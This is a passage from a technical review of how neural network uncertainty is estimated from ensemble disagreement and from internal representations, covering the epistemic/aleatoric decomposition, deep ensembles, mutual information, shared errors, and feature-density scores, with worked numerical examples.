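# Ensemble Disagreement and Internal Representations as Sources of Uncertainty Estimates

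## What an uncertainty estimate measures, and two places to look for it

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely a model's prediction is to be wrong. Neural networks, the layered numerical models behind image classifiers and chatbots, do not produce a trustworthy one by default. Researchers can get one in two broad ways. They can train several networks for the same task and measure how much their predictions differ on a given input, or they can compute the estimate from a single network's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces on the way to an answer.

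A language model, a network trained to predict text, may correctly tell someone with type 1 diabetes that they lack insulin, then answer a question about their treatment in equally fluent prose. The fluency doesn't show whether the second answer is right, and asking the model how sure it is helps little. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* covers models from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.1-70b, all since superseded, and reports that they typically rated their confidence at 90 to 100 out of 100. The ratings stayed above 80 whether the answer was right or wrong. The probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer was a more useful signal, because in every model it exceeded 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

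### Two kinds of uncertainty

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) compares the question about type 1 diabetes with "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" The hormone question has one right answer (insulin), so a model that splits its probability between insulin and something else has failed to learn a fact. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has failed to learn and which more data or a better model could reduce. The medication question has several right answers (metformin, sulfonylureas, DPP-4 inhibitors), some more common than others, so even a perfect model would spread its probability over them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains when there is nothing left to learn because the question has several right answers or the outcome is random.

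The two call for different responses. A model that is uncertain about the hormone is a poor source on diabetes. But spreading probability over three drugs may correctly reflect medical practice, and the user needs a doctor to choose among them.

The usual description of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible applies to the question as worded. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which omits the kind of pain and everything about the patient. The spread of possible answers is aleatoric, but a follow-up question would shrink it, so they propose a system that asks for clarification before it answers. Other questions keep their spread even when they are carefully worded. For example, someone asked to name one essential component of the fire triangle can correctly say heat, fuel or oxygen.

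### Splitting the total

The distinction has an exact form. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, counting answers with the same meaning as one answer, and $p^*(y)$ for the true probability of that answer. Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{H(p^*),\ \text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p),\ \text{epistemic}}$$

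The left side is the average penalty $-\log p(y)$ over answers $y$ drawn from the true distribution $p^*$. The penalty is large when the model gave little probability to the answer drawn. $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the model. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra average penalty for using $p$ in place of $p^*$, and it is zero only when the two match.

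One of the questions that Tomov and colleagues use has two answers: "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" They counted supporting mentions in English Wikipedia, 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, and took the shares as the true distribution, $p^* = (0.67, 0.33)$. Now imagine a model that gives Elsa 0.9 and Anna 0.1. With natural logarithms:

- total: $-0.67\ln 0.9 - 0.33\ln 0.1 = 0.830$
- aleatoric: $-0.67\ln 0.67 - 0.33\ln 0.33 = 0.634$
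- epistemic: $0.830 - 0.634 = 0.196$

Most of this model's uncertainty about the princess is therefore aleatoric. But that conclusion depended on knowing $p^*$. Keep the same prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, change only the truth, and the split changes completely:

| True probabilities | Aleatoric, $H(p^*)$ | Epistemic, KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): one right answer, the favoured one | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
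| (0.9, 0.1): the prediction is exactly right | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| (0.67, 0.33): the *Frozen* question | 0.634 | 0.196 | 0.830 |
| (0, 1): one right answer, the other one | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

Tomov and colleagues prove the general version. For any prediction $p$, there is one possible truth under which the epistemic uncertainty is zero and another under which it is at least $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of answers. No formula that takes only $p$ as input can tell these cases apart. In practice $p^*$ is unknown, so, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the decomposition cannot be used directly as a method. It defines the quantity to be estimated, and every practical estimate is a proxy for one of its terms.

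In the easy case, a question has a single right answer. The aleatoric term then vanishes and the epistemic term becomes $-\log p$ of that answer, so low confidence in the right answer and epistemic uncertainty are the same thing. Most benchmarks consist of such questions, so a good result on them is weak evidence about the type 2 diabetes question.

### Hidden states, probes and ensembles

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector of activations for each token, called the hidden state, which is often thousands of numbers long. The final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. This step may lose information that bears on reliability, which is the main reason to examine the hidden states themselves. They are also practical to use because they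 are available before the model answers. Liu and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the network has processed the whole question but has not begun the answer.

To turn a hidden state into a score, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from hidden states. The one in *Mind the Ambiguity* is about as simple as a probe can be:

$$\hat{u} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)$$

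Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight per activation, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained this probe on clear medical questions, labelled 0, and vague rewrites of them, labelled 1, so its output estimates ambiguity. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto used almost the same design in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), but their labels recorded whether a proposed answer was medically correct. Tomov and colleagues trained probes to predict the KL term. The architecture barely differs among these papers, so the labels determine which kind of uncertainty the probe estimates.

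An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task and queried on the same input. The members must differ, sometimes only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, and sometimes in architecture or training data. Tomov and colleagues, for example, combined language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The uncertainty estimate is the members' disagreement, measured by variance when they predict numbers and by mutual information when they predict class probabilities. The usual rationale, given by Rudner and Toner (2024) in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, is that members will probably agree on inputs that resemble the training data and may disagree on inputs that do not. Rudner and Toner also warn that several members can give the same wrong answer and create a false impression of confidence. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and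 Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make this concern precise for models of limited size. If no model of that size can represent the truth, all members share some error, which their disagreement does not measure.

Ensemble disagreement measures differences between trained models, while a representation-based estimate is any score computed from the hidden states of one model. If every member of an ensemble has learned the same false claim about a drug, disagreement will be close to zero, but a probe might still flag the answer if the hidden state resembles those of the wrong answers in its training set. Unlike disagreement, though, a probe requires someone to collect examples labelled for errors, and new questions may look nothing like those examples.

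### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score from any source can be good in two separate senses. The first is ranking, or discrimination, which means that errors should get higher uncertainty than correct answers. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a random error gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct answer. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a confidence score, the order is reversed. AUROC needs a yes-or-no outcome, so when the outcome is a quantity, such as the size of a numerical error, researchers use a rank correlation instead. Spearman's version correlates the ranks of the scores with the ranks of the outcomes, and Kendall's compares the number of pairs that the score puts in the right order with the number that it reverses.

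Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Rudner and Toner's example of a system that reads eye scans, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease should show disease. A common summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Another summary, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower values are better for both.

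Five invented predictions show how much a score's ranking quality and calibration can differ. The first score below is the raw one, the second subtracts 0.9 from it and multiplies the result by 10, and the third is the same for every answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Raw confidence | Stretched | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | yes | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | no | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
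| 4 | no | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | no | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **ECE (ten bins)** | | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the raw score ranks the correct answer higher in all six, so its AUROC is perfect. It is also very overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.95 against an accuracy of 0.40. Stretching the scores removes much of the overconfidence without changing the AUROC. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that no strictly increasing rescaling can change an AUROC, because it never changes which of two scores is larger. Rank correlations stay the same for the same reason. The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 40% of the answers are correct, but it is useless for deciding which answers to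 check. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a language-model equivalent, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency, which is also fully calibrated.

Real scores often behave like the raw column. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.775 on questions in the style they were trained on, but their mean ECE was 0.341 across sixteen combinations of model and writing style. Researchers usually want an ECE below 0.05. The method that ranks best also tends not to be the best calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight uncertainty scores on questions about medical images. For one model, Molmo-72B, the score based on the probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.598 and an ECE of 0.346. Averaging over all the tokens of the response lowered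 the ECE to 0.119, but it also lowered the AUROC to 0.513, barely above chance.

Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. With some labelled answers, one can fit a curve that rescales the scores. Mishra and colleagues did this with a standard logistic curve (Platt scaling) and cut the mean ECE to 0.135, which is still high. Such a curve can't fix a score that ranks answers badly. This is a reason to look at AUROC first when comparing methods, but a curve fitted on one kind of data may fail on another, and some decisions need the probability itself. A hospital that can recheck only the most doubtful tenth of its scans needs a good ranking, while a doctor deciding whether a patient needs further tests has to know whether the chance of disease is 0.1% or 30%.

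### What a chooser has to find out

Anyone choosing between an ensemble and a representation-based estimate, or judging someone else's choice, needs answers to four questions. What resources does it take to build the estimate and to run it on every query? Does the estimate track error on data like those the model will receive in use, and on questions with more than one right answer? Can anyone trace a high score to its source, such as a missing fact, a vague question or an unfamiliar input? Can the estimate be improved when it falls short, or used to improve the model?

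## Estimating uncertainty from disagreement among models

Combining several neural networks usually makes predictions more accurate, and researchers did it for that reason long before they used the differences between the networks to measure uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the deep ensemble, which is now the standard method. The main alternatives at the time were Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. These required large changes to the training procedure, whereas a deep ensemble only requires repeating ordinary training several times.

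### The deep-ensemble recipe

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution. A classifier gives one probability per class. A network that predicts a number gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$.
2. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers qualifies, and so does the Brier score. For numbers, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, where $y$ is the observed value. A larger $\sigma^2$ raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best variance is the typical squared error.
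3. Make $M$ copies of the network, five by default, and give each one its own random starting weights.
4. Train every copy on the whole training set, each in its own random order. The copies never interact, so they can train in parallel.
5. Optionally, add a slightly altered copy of each training input, shifted by 1% of the input's range in the direction that most increases the loss, and keep the original label. This makes the predictions change more smoothly around the training data.
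6. To answer a query, run all the copies on it and average their probabilities.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and shuffling the training data made the ensemble members different enough. They also tried bagging, an older technique in which each member trains on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the training set. After $N$ draws from $N$ examples, the chance of missing a particular example is $(1-1/N)^N \approx 0.37$, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse. Deep networks benefit from more data and tend to reach different solutions from different starting weights anyway.

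When the members predict numbers, the variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

Here $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means. Suppose one member predicts 10 and another predicts 14, each with a variance of 1. The combined mean is 12 and the combined variance is $1 + 4 = 5$, where the 1 is the noise the members predict and the 4 is their disagreement. On 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed that an uncertainty estimate that included learned variances was better than the spread of networks trained to output only a single number.

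The main measures of quality used for deep ensembles, the log loss and the Brier score, evaluate the averaged prediction. Averaging can improve both scores by making overconfident predictions less extreme, even if disagreement among the models is a poor indicator of which predictions are wrong. A good score for a deep ensemble therefore does not always show that disagreement is a good estimate of uncertainty, so it is worth checking whether the researchers scored the averaged prediction or the disagreement.

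### Turning predictions into a score

For class probabilities, the usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $H$ is the entropy. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes this as the mutual information between the predicted class and the index of the member. In other words, it is how much one would learn about the predicted class, on average, from finding out which member made the prediction. If all members give the same probabilities, one would learn nothing.

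Here are three cases with two members and two classes, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

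The averaged prediction is 0.5 / 0.5 both when the members contradict each other and when each gives even odds. The disagreement score distinguishes the two cases because it is zero only when the members agree. For a fair coin, even odds are correct and zero is the right epistemic uncertainty. But the score would also be zero if two members gave even odds because both had failed to learn whether a drug is safe. The average entropy is often called aleatoric uncertainty, but, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, it also contains any epistemic uncertainty that all the members share.

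Two identical predictions of 0.9 / 0.1 also give zero disagreement, even if the second class is the only right answer and each member's epistemic uncertainty is therefore 2.303.

Using mutual information also means making a disputed assumption about what the greatest possible uncertainty is. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. One person considers every bias equally plausible. Another is sure that the coin always lands on the same side, but doesn't know which. Both should predict heads with probability 0.5, so the entropy of the average is 0.693 for each. Averaged over all possible biases, the entropy of a toss is 0.5, so the first person's score is 0.193. A coin that always lands the same way has no entropy, so the second person's score is 0.693. A reader who thinks the first person is more ignorant will find these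 scores the wrong way round.

Applying a different formula to the same predictions can change which inputs look most uncertain. Suppose that two members assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the first class on one input, and 0.99 and 0.79 on another. The gap is 0.2 both times, so a score based on its size would treat the two inputs alike. Mutual information is 0.020 for the first input, where the members favour different classes, and 0.062 for the second, where they favour the same class. The second value is higher because entropy changes fastest near 0 and 1.

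Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared six uncertainty scores on the same sets of predictions. Three treat the predictions as equally likely candidates: mutual information, a variance computed class by class, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from the single distribution closest to them all. The other three consider every distribution that stays between the lowest and highest probabilities the members give each class. One of these, the generalized Hartley measure, reflects how much probability those limits leave unassigned to any single class.

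The Wasserstein distance ranked first on all four datasets when the task was to discard the most doubtful predictions and be accurate on the rest, but the differences were tiny. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate was 0.982 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.981 for mutual information. The differences were larger when the task was to detect inputs unlike the training data. The generalized Hartley measure ranked first on all four of these tests. When the training data was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers, its AUROC was 0.830, compared with 0.817 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.766 for mutual information.

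These figures are averages over six ways of generating the predictions, only one of which was a deep ensemble of five networks, so they don't show how much a deep ensemble would gain. The generalized Hartley measure also requires a sum over every subset of the classes, which is feasible for ten classes (1,024 subsets) but not for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The Wasserstein distance doesn't have this problem, and Wang and colleagues found it better than mutual information, the conventional choice, on all eight tests. This is some evidence that mutual information is not the best measure to use.

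### Where the differences between members come from

The meaning of a disagreement score depends on what differed between the ensemble members during training. If only the random seed differed, disagreement shows how much the answer can vary given the same data and architecture. The starting weights appear to matter much more than the data order. In small language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, changing both increased disagreement by only about 4% on average compared with changing the starting weights alone. Members that share part of their training take less compute to produce, but they differ less.

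If the members also train on different subsets of the data, their disagreement partly reflects which examples each one had. This is common in medical image segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or other structure in a scan. Researchers often use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. They do this to test each model on the part it did not train on, but they can also use the five models as an ensemble without further training. Any two models share three of the five parts, and each scan is missing from the training data of exactly one model. A rare anatomy that occurs in only one part might therefore cause disagreement just because one model never trained on it.

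Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, reviewed recent studies of uncertainty in segmentation and found that cross-validation ensembles were often called deep ensembles. They then compared an ensemble of five cross-validation models with a true deep ensemble of five models trained on the same data with different seeds. They used three datasets in which several experts had outlined the same images. The deep ensemble was better calibrated and better at detecting failed segmentations, with no loss of segmentation accuracy, but disagreement within the cross-validation ensemble sometimes matched disagreement among the experts more closely.

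Kirscher and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is better for deciding which scans to refer to a person, while a cross-validation ensemble may indicate which images are ambiguous. The advice on referral fits the earlier finding that bagging made deep ensembles worse. The advice on ambiguity has weaker support, because the cross-validation ensemble matched the experts more closely on only some datasets. Someone who reads that a segmentation tool uses a "deep ensemble" should find out how its members were trained.

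Members may also differ in architecture, or come from different developers with different training data. This makes their errors more varied, but some members may also be better than others. Disagreement between a strong and a weak language model can simply mean that the weak one is wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note the related problem that an ensemble of unequal members can beat its average member without beating its best one.

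### Errors that all members share

Ensemble members often share some of their error, and two members with the same wrong answer are an extreme case. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much error the members share in ensembles of language models, and how this changes with the number of parameters. Most of their ensembles consisted of public models. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families each provide several models that differ only in the seed, at sizes from 7 million to 9.7 billion parameters. DataDecide has one series trained on C4, a corpus of cleaned web text, and another trained on Dolma, a mixture of web text, books, code and other sources. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also paired models of similar size from two generations of the Qwen family, and trained their own small models to predict text one character at a time. They tested the models on web text collected in August 2026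 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it.

They begin with the average log loss of the members, $\bar{L}$, which is the average of $-\ln p$ for the token that actually comes next. Subtracting the aleatoric part, $E$, leaves the epistemic part, $\bar{L} - E$. They then combine the members into a single prediction with loss $L_{\text{ens}}$, which gives

$$\bar{L} - E = \underbrace{(\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

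Disagreement among the members reflects only the error that cancels when their predictions are combined, not the error that remains in the combined prediction.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly combine the members by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. With this method, the visible part equals the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to the members, so one can compute it without knowing the right answer. For the contradictory pair in the table above, the visible part is 0.511 and the mutual information is 0.368. The two measures are nearly equal when the members' predictions are close together, and they fall at similar rates as models get larger.

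The largest DataDecide models trained on C4 have 1.28 billion parameters. The three members have an average loss of 0.510 nats per byte of text, and their combined prediction has a loss of 0.496. The difference, which measures their disagreement, is 0.014, or an estimated 0.021 for an unlimited number of members. The best estimate of $E$ is 0.317, which makes the epistemic loss 0.193. The corrected difference is only about 11% of that loss.

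Both parts shrink as models grow, but at different rates. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a power law to each, with the visible part proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$ and the invisible part to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in each member. The last column below, calculated from their exponents, shows how much the ratio of visible to invisible loss rises when $N$ increases tenfold.

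| Family | Sizes used in the fit | Visible, $\gamma$ | Invisible, $\alpha$ | Rise in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–405M | 0.200 | 0.285 | 22% |
| DataDecide C4 | 76M–1.28B | 0.162 | 0.240 | 20% |
| DataDecide Dolma | 191M–1.28B | 0.152 | 0.256 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5/Qwen3 pairs | 0.5B–15B | 0.118 | 0.276 | 44% |
| Delphi | 447M–9.7B | 0.200 | 0.326 | 34% |
| Character models | 0.9M–170M | 0.082 | 0.170 | 23% |

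For DataDecide C4, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the visible part of the epistemic loss by $10^{-0.162} \approx 0.69$ and the invisible part by $10^{-0.240} \approx 0.58$, so the ratio of visible to invisible rises by a factor of $0.69/0.58 \approx 1.2$. Starting from 1.28 billion parameters, this increase would raise the visible share from about 11% to about 13%. Extended to a trillion parameters, far beyond any model in this family, the fitted curves give a share of 17%.

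The exponents are sensitive to which models are included in the fit. For Pythia, the 0.200 in the table comes from only the three sizes above 60 million parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also report a visible exponent of 0.138, from a fit to five sizes starting at 14 million. Both values describe a slow decline, but neither is precise because the fits use so few points.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows $E$. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider values from 0.260 to 0.334, with the upper limit set by the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved on the same text. Across this range, the projected share at a trillion parameters for DataDecide C4 ranges from 10% to 20%. The share rises with model size for every value in this range, but for this family the trend would reverse if $E$ were below about 0.20. The decline in disagreement doesn't depend on $E$.

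Along with limited model size, the training text contributes to the invisible part, because members trained on the same text share its errors and omissions. Most of the larger models were also trained on more text, so the exponents describe growth in both parameters and data.

Because the visible part shrinks as models grow, a threshold for "high disagreement" chosen on a small model will be too high for a large one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to make ensemble members differ more by penalizing similarity during training. Disagreement rose at every model size, but mostly because the members got worse. Their individual losses rose, which largely cancelled the benefit of combining them.

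### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

Larger language models predict text better, so they presumably disagree less partly because they have learned more. But learning does not seem to explain a similar fall in disagreement that Kirsch describes. He trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied the width of the networks' layers. As the networks became wider, accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits, and pictures of clothing, which none of the networks had trained on. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

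His proposed explanation starts with ensembles of ensembles. Suppose half the members of a large ensemble predict 0.9 / 0.1 and half predict 0.1 / 0.9. The disagreement among them is 0.368. Now pair each member with one of the other kind and average the predictions within each pair. Every pair predicts 0.5 / 0.5, so the disagreement between pairs is zero, and all of the original disagreement is within the pairs. If the members are grouped at random instead, the disagreement between groups approaches zero as the groups grow, because their averages approach the same prediction.

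Kirsch demonstrated this on a simple curve-fitting problem with ten groups of networks, increasing the size of each group from 1 network to 64. He also divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of up to 12. Larger groups disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, and the AUROC for distinguishing these from familiar images fell modestly. However, increasing the group size in that experiment also reduced the number of groups, down to two, which lowers mutual information by itself. The curve-fitting experiment avoids this problem because the number of groups stayed at ten.

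Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network itself acts like an ensemble, an effect he calls implicit ensembling. Each layer adds up the contributions of many units, so the network may amount to an average of many smaller networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch accepts that other explanations could fit the same results.

Disagreement can fall without becoming less useful. In the MNIST experiment, the scores fell as width increased, but the AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing rose slightly because the ranking of the two kinds of picture did not get worse. Kirsch notes that earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath found that performance deteriorated markedly with CIFAR-10. The collapse therefore always matters to someone who relies on the size of the score, but whether it harms the ranking seems to depend on the data.

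If a wide network does contain many smaller ones, we should be able to separate them and measure their disagreement. Kirsch calls this implicit ensemble extraction and tried it in two ways. For MNIST, he kept the weights of one wide network fixed and learned ten masks that each switch off some rows and columns of the weight matrices. The training objective favoured masks that differed from each other but still gave accurate predictions. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten wide networks trained separately.

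This is encouraging because it needs only one trained network, but it doesn't show that the network already contained the disagreement. Kirsch selected the masks for being different, and the similarity penalty in the language models shows that one can create disagreement without gaining information about errors. The entropy of the sub-networks' averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network's output, which requires no extraction.

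The other method needs no further training. Many image classifiers compute features for each region of an image and average them before making the final prediction. Kirsch removed the averaging step from several classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and obtained a separate prediction for each region, up to 49 per image in most of the models. He used the disagreement between regions to decide which images to reject. For the ResNet classifiers, a common type of image network, this gave better accuracy and log loss on the remaining images than rejecting by the entropy of the original prediction, but worse calibration. After he rescaled the models' probabilities to improve their calibration, the advantage remained only among the images with the lowest uncertainty. Regions might also disagree simply because the object appears in only some of them. Kirsch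 calls the results "mixed but promising".

### Members that learn the same shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not when the model is deployed. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise grass. Shortcuts are probably a serious problem for ensembles, because members trained on the same photographs may all learn the same shortcut and agree on wrong answers.

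Wimmer and colleagues tested how shortcuts affect disagreement, and mostly found the opposite. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and added a shortcut to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. In one version they coloured the whole image according to its class, and in another they added a single coloured pixel. They trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on ordinary handwritten zeros, which belong to none of the classes.

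When most or all of the training images were coloured, the members contradicted each other on most of the zeros. Each member was almost fully confident in its answer, and mutual information was close to its maximum. The single pixel had a similar but weaker effect. Without any shortcut, the members varied in confidence and disagreement, and few of the zeros produced a complete contradiction. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that shortcuts cause conflict because only one relationship between images and classes is correct, while the members can learn many false ones.

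However, the test images had no colour, so the members had to classify them without the feature that had been most useful in training and could easily disagree. A zero in the colour of the first class would have been a harder test, because three members that had all learned to rely on colour would probably have chosen the first class with high confidence. Similarly, an ensemble that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them may disagree about a cow on a beach but agree that a sheep in a field is a cow.

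Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts may cause no disagreement if all members learn the same one. They saw signs of this when every training image contained the coloured pixel. The members disagreed at first, then began to agree again as training continued. The experiment is small, with three members, simple images and three repetitions, so it can't show how often either outcome occurs in practice. It does show that disagreement is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is, because the zeros were equally unfamiliar to every ensemble but produced far more disagreement in those trained on coloured images.

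## Estimating uncertainty from a model's internal representations

Hidden states offer a more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs than disagreement among models, because researchers can compare the state a new input produces with the states the training data produced. Researchers can also use hidden states to estimate how tightly the training data constrain a final layer's weights, or to train a probe that predicts errors. All three methods work with a single network, but they need different labels and fail for different reasons.

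### Distance and density

In an image classifier, researchers usually take the hidden state just before the final layer and call its entries features. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, fit a simple probability distribution to the features of the training images and use it to score new ones:

1. Train a classifier as usual, with one constraint on the weights that guards against a failure called feature collapse.
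2. Run the training images through the finished network and record the feature vector $z$ of each.
3. For each class $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of its feature vectors, and the share $\pi_c$ of images that belong to it.
4. Score a new image by the density of its features, $q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell-shaped Gaussian density. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty.

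Fitting the density requires only the class labels already used to train the classifier, and nobody has to collect wrong answers or examples of unfamiliar images. But converting the density into a probability of error requires labelled answers.

The covariance matrix matters because features vary more in some directions than in others. Inside each Gaussian is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

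which measures a difference relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. Take two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{4/4}=1$ and $\sqrt{4/0.25}=4$. Density is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, so the second point is about 1,800 times less likely than the first. A value of 2 is ordinary for the first feature and four standard deviations out for the second.

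Some methods use the Mahalanobis distance itself as the score. Mukhoti and colleagues describe an earlier one, by Lee and colleagues, that used a single covariance matrix for all classes. Sharing the matrix helps when each class has fewer training images than the network has features. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class, while the wide residual network common in these experiments has 640 features. A covariance matrix computed from 500 vectors in 640 dimensions has no inverse, so a separate matrix for each class would need an adjustment, such as adding a small constant to the diagonal.

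Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score distinguished its test images from three unfamiliar collections. These AUROCs are averages over 25 runs:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Feature density, one network | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Entropy of the average, five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
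| Mutual information, five networks | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

One network with a density score recognised unfamiliar images about as well as an ensemble of five networks. Recognising errors on familiar images is a different task. The ensemble was also slightly more accurate at classifying (96.6% against 96.0%), and a density score can't change a network's accuracy.

The density of a network's internal representations is a poor measure of how ambiguous an input is. Mukhoti and colleagues added ambiguous digits to MNIST, such as shapes that could be a 4 or a 9, and found that their densities overlapped with those of clear digits, because both kinds were in the training data. The entropy of the network's output separated the two kinds, but it was arbitrary for unfamiliar pictures of clothing, where it could be high in one trained network and low in another. They therefore use density to estimate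 epistemic uncertainty and output entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy is meaningful only when the density indicates that the input is familiar.

A single distance score can confuse epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, covers DUQ, which scores an image by its distance from the centre of each class without separating the two. An ambiguous digit lies between two class centres, and Mukhoti and colleagues point out that it can be as far from both as a picture of a shoe is.

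### Feature collapse

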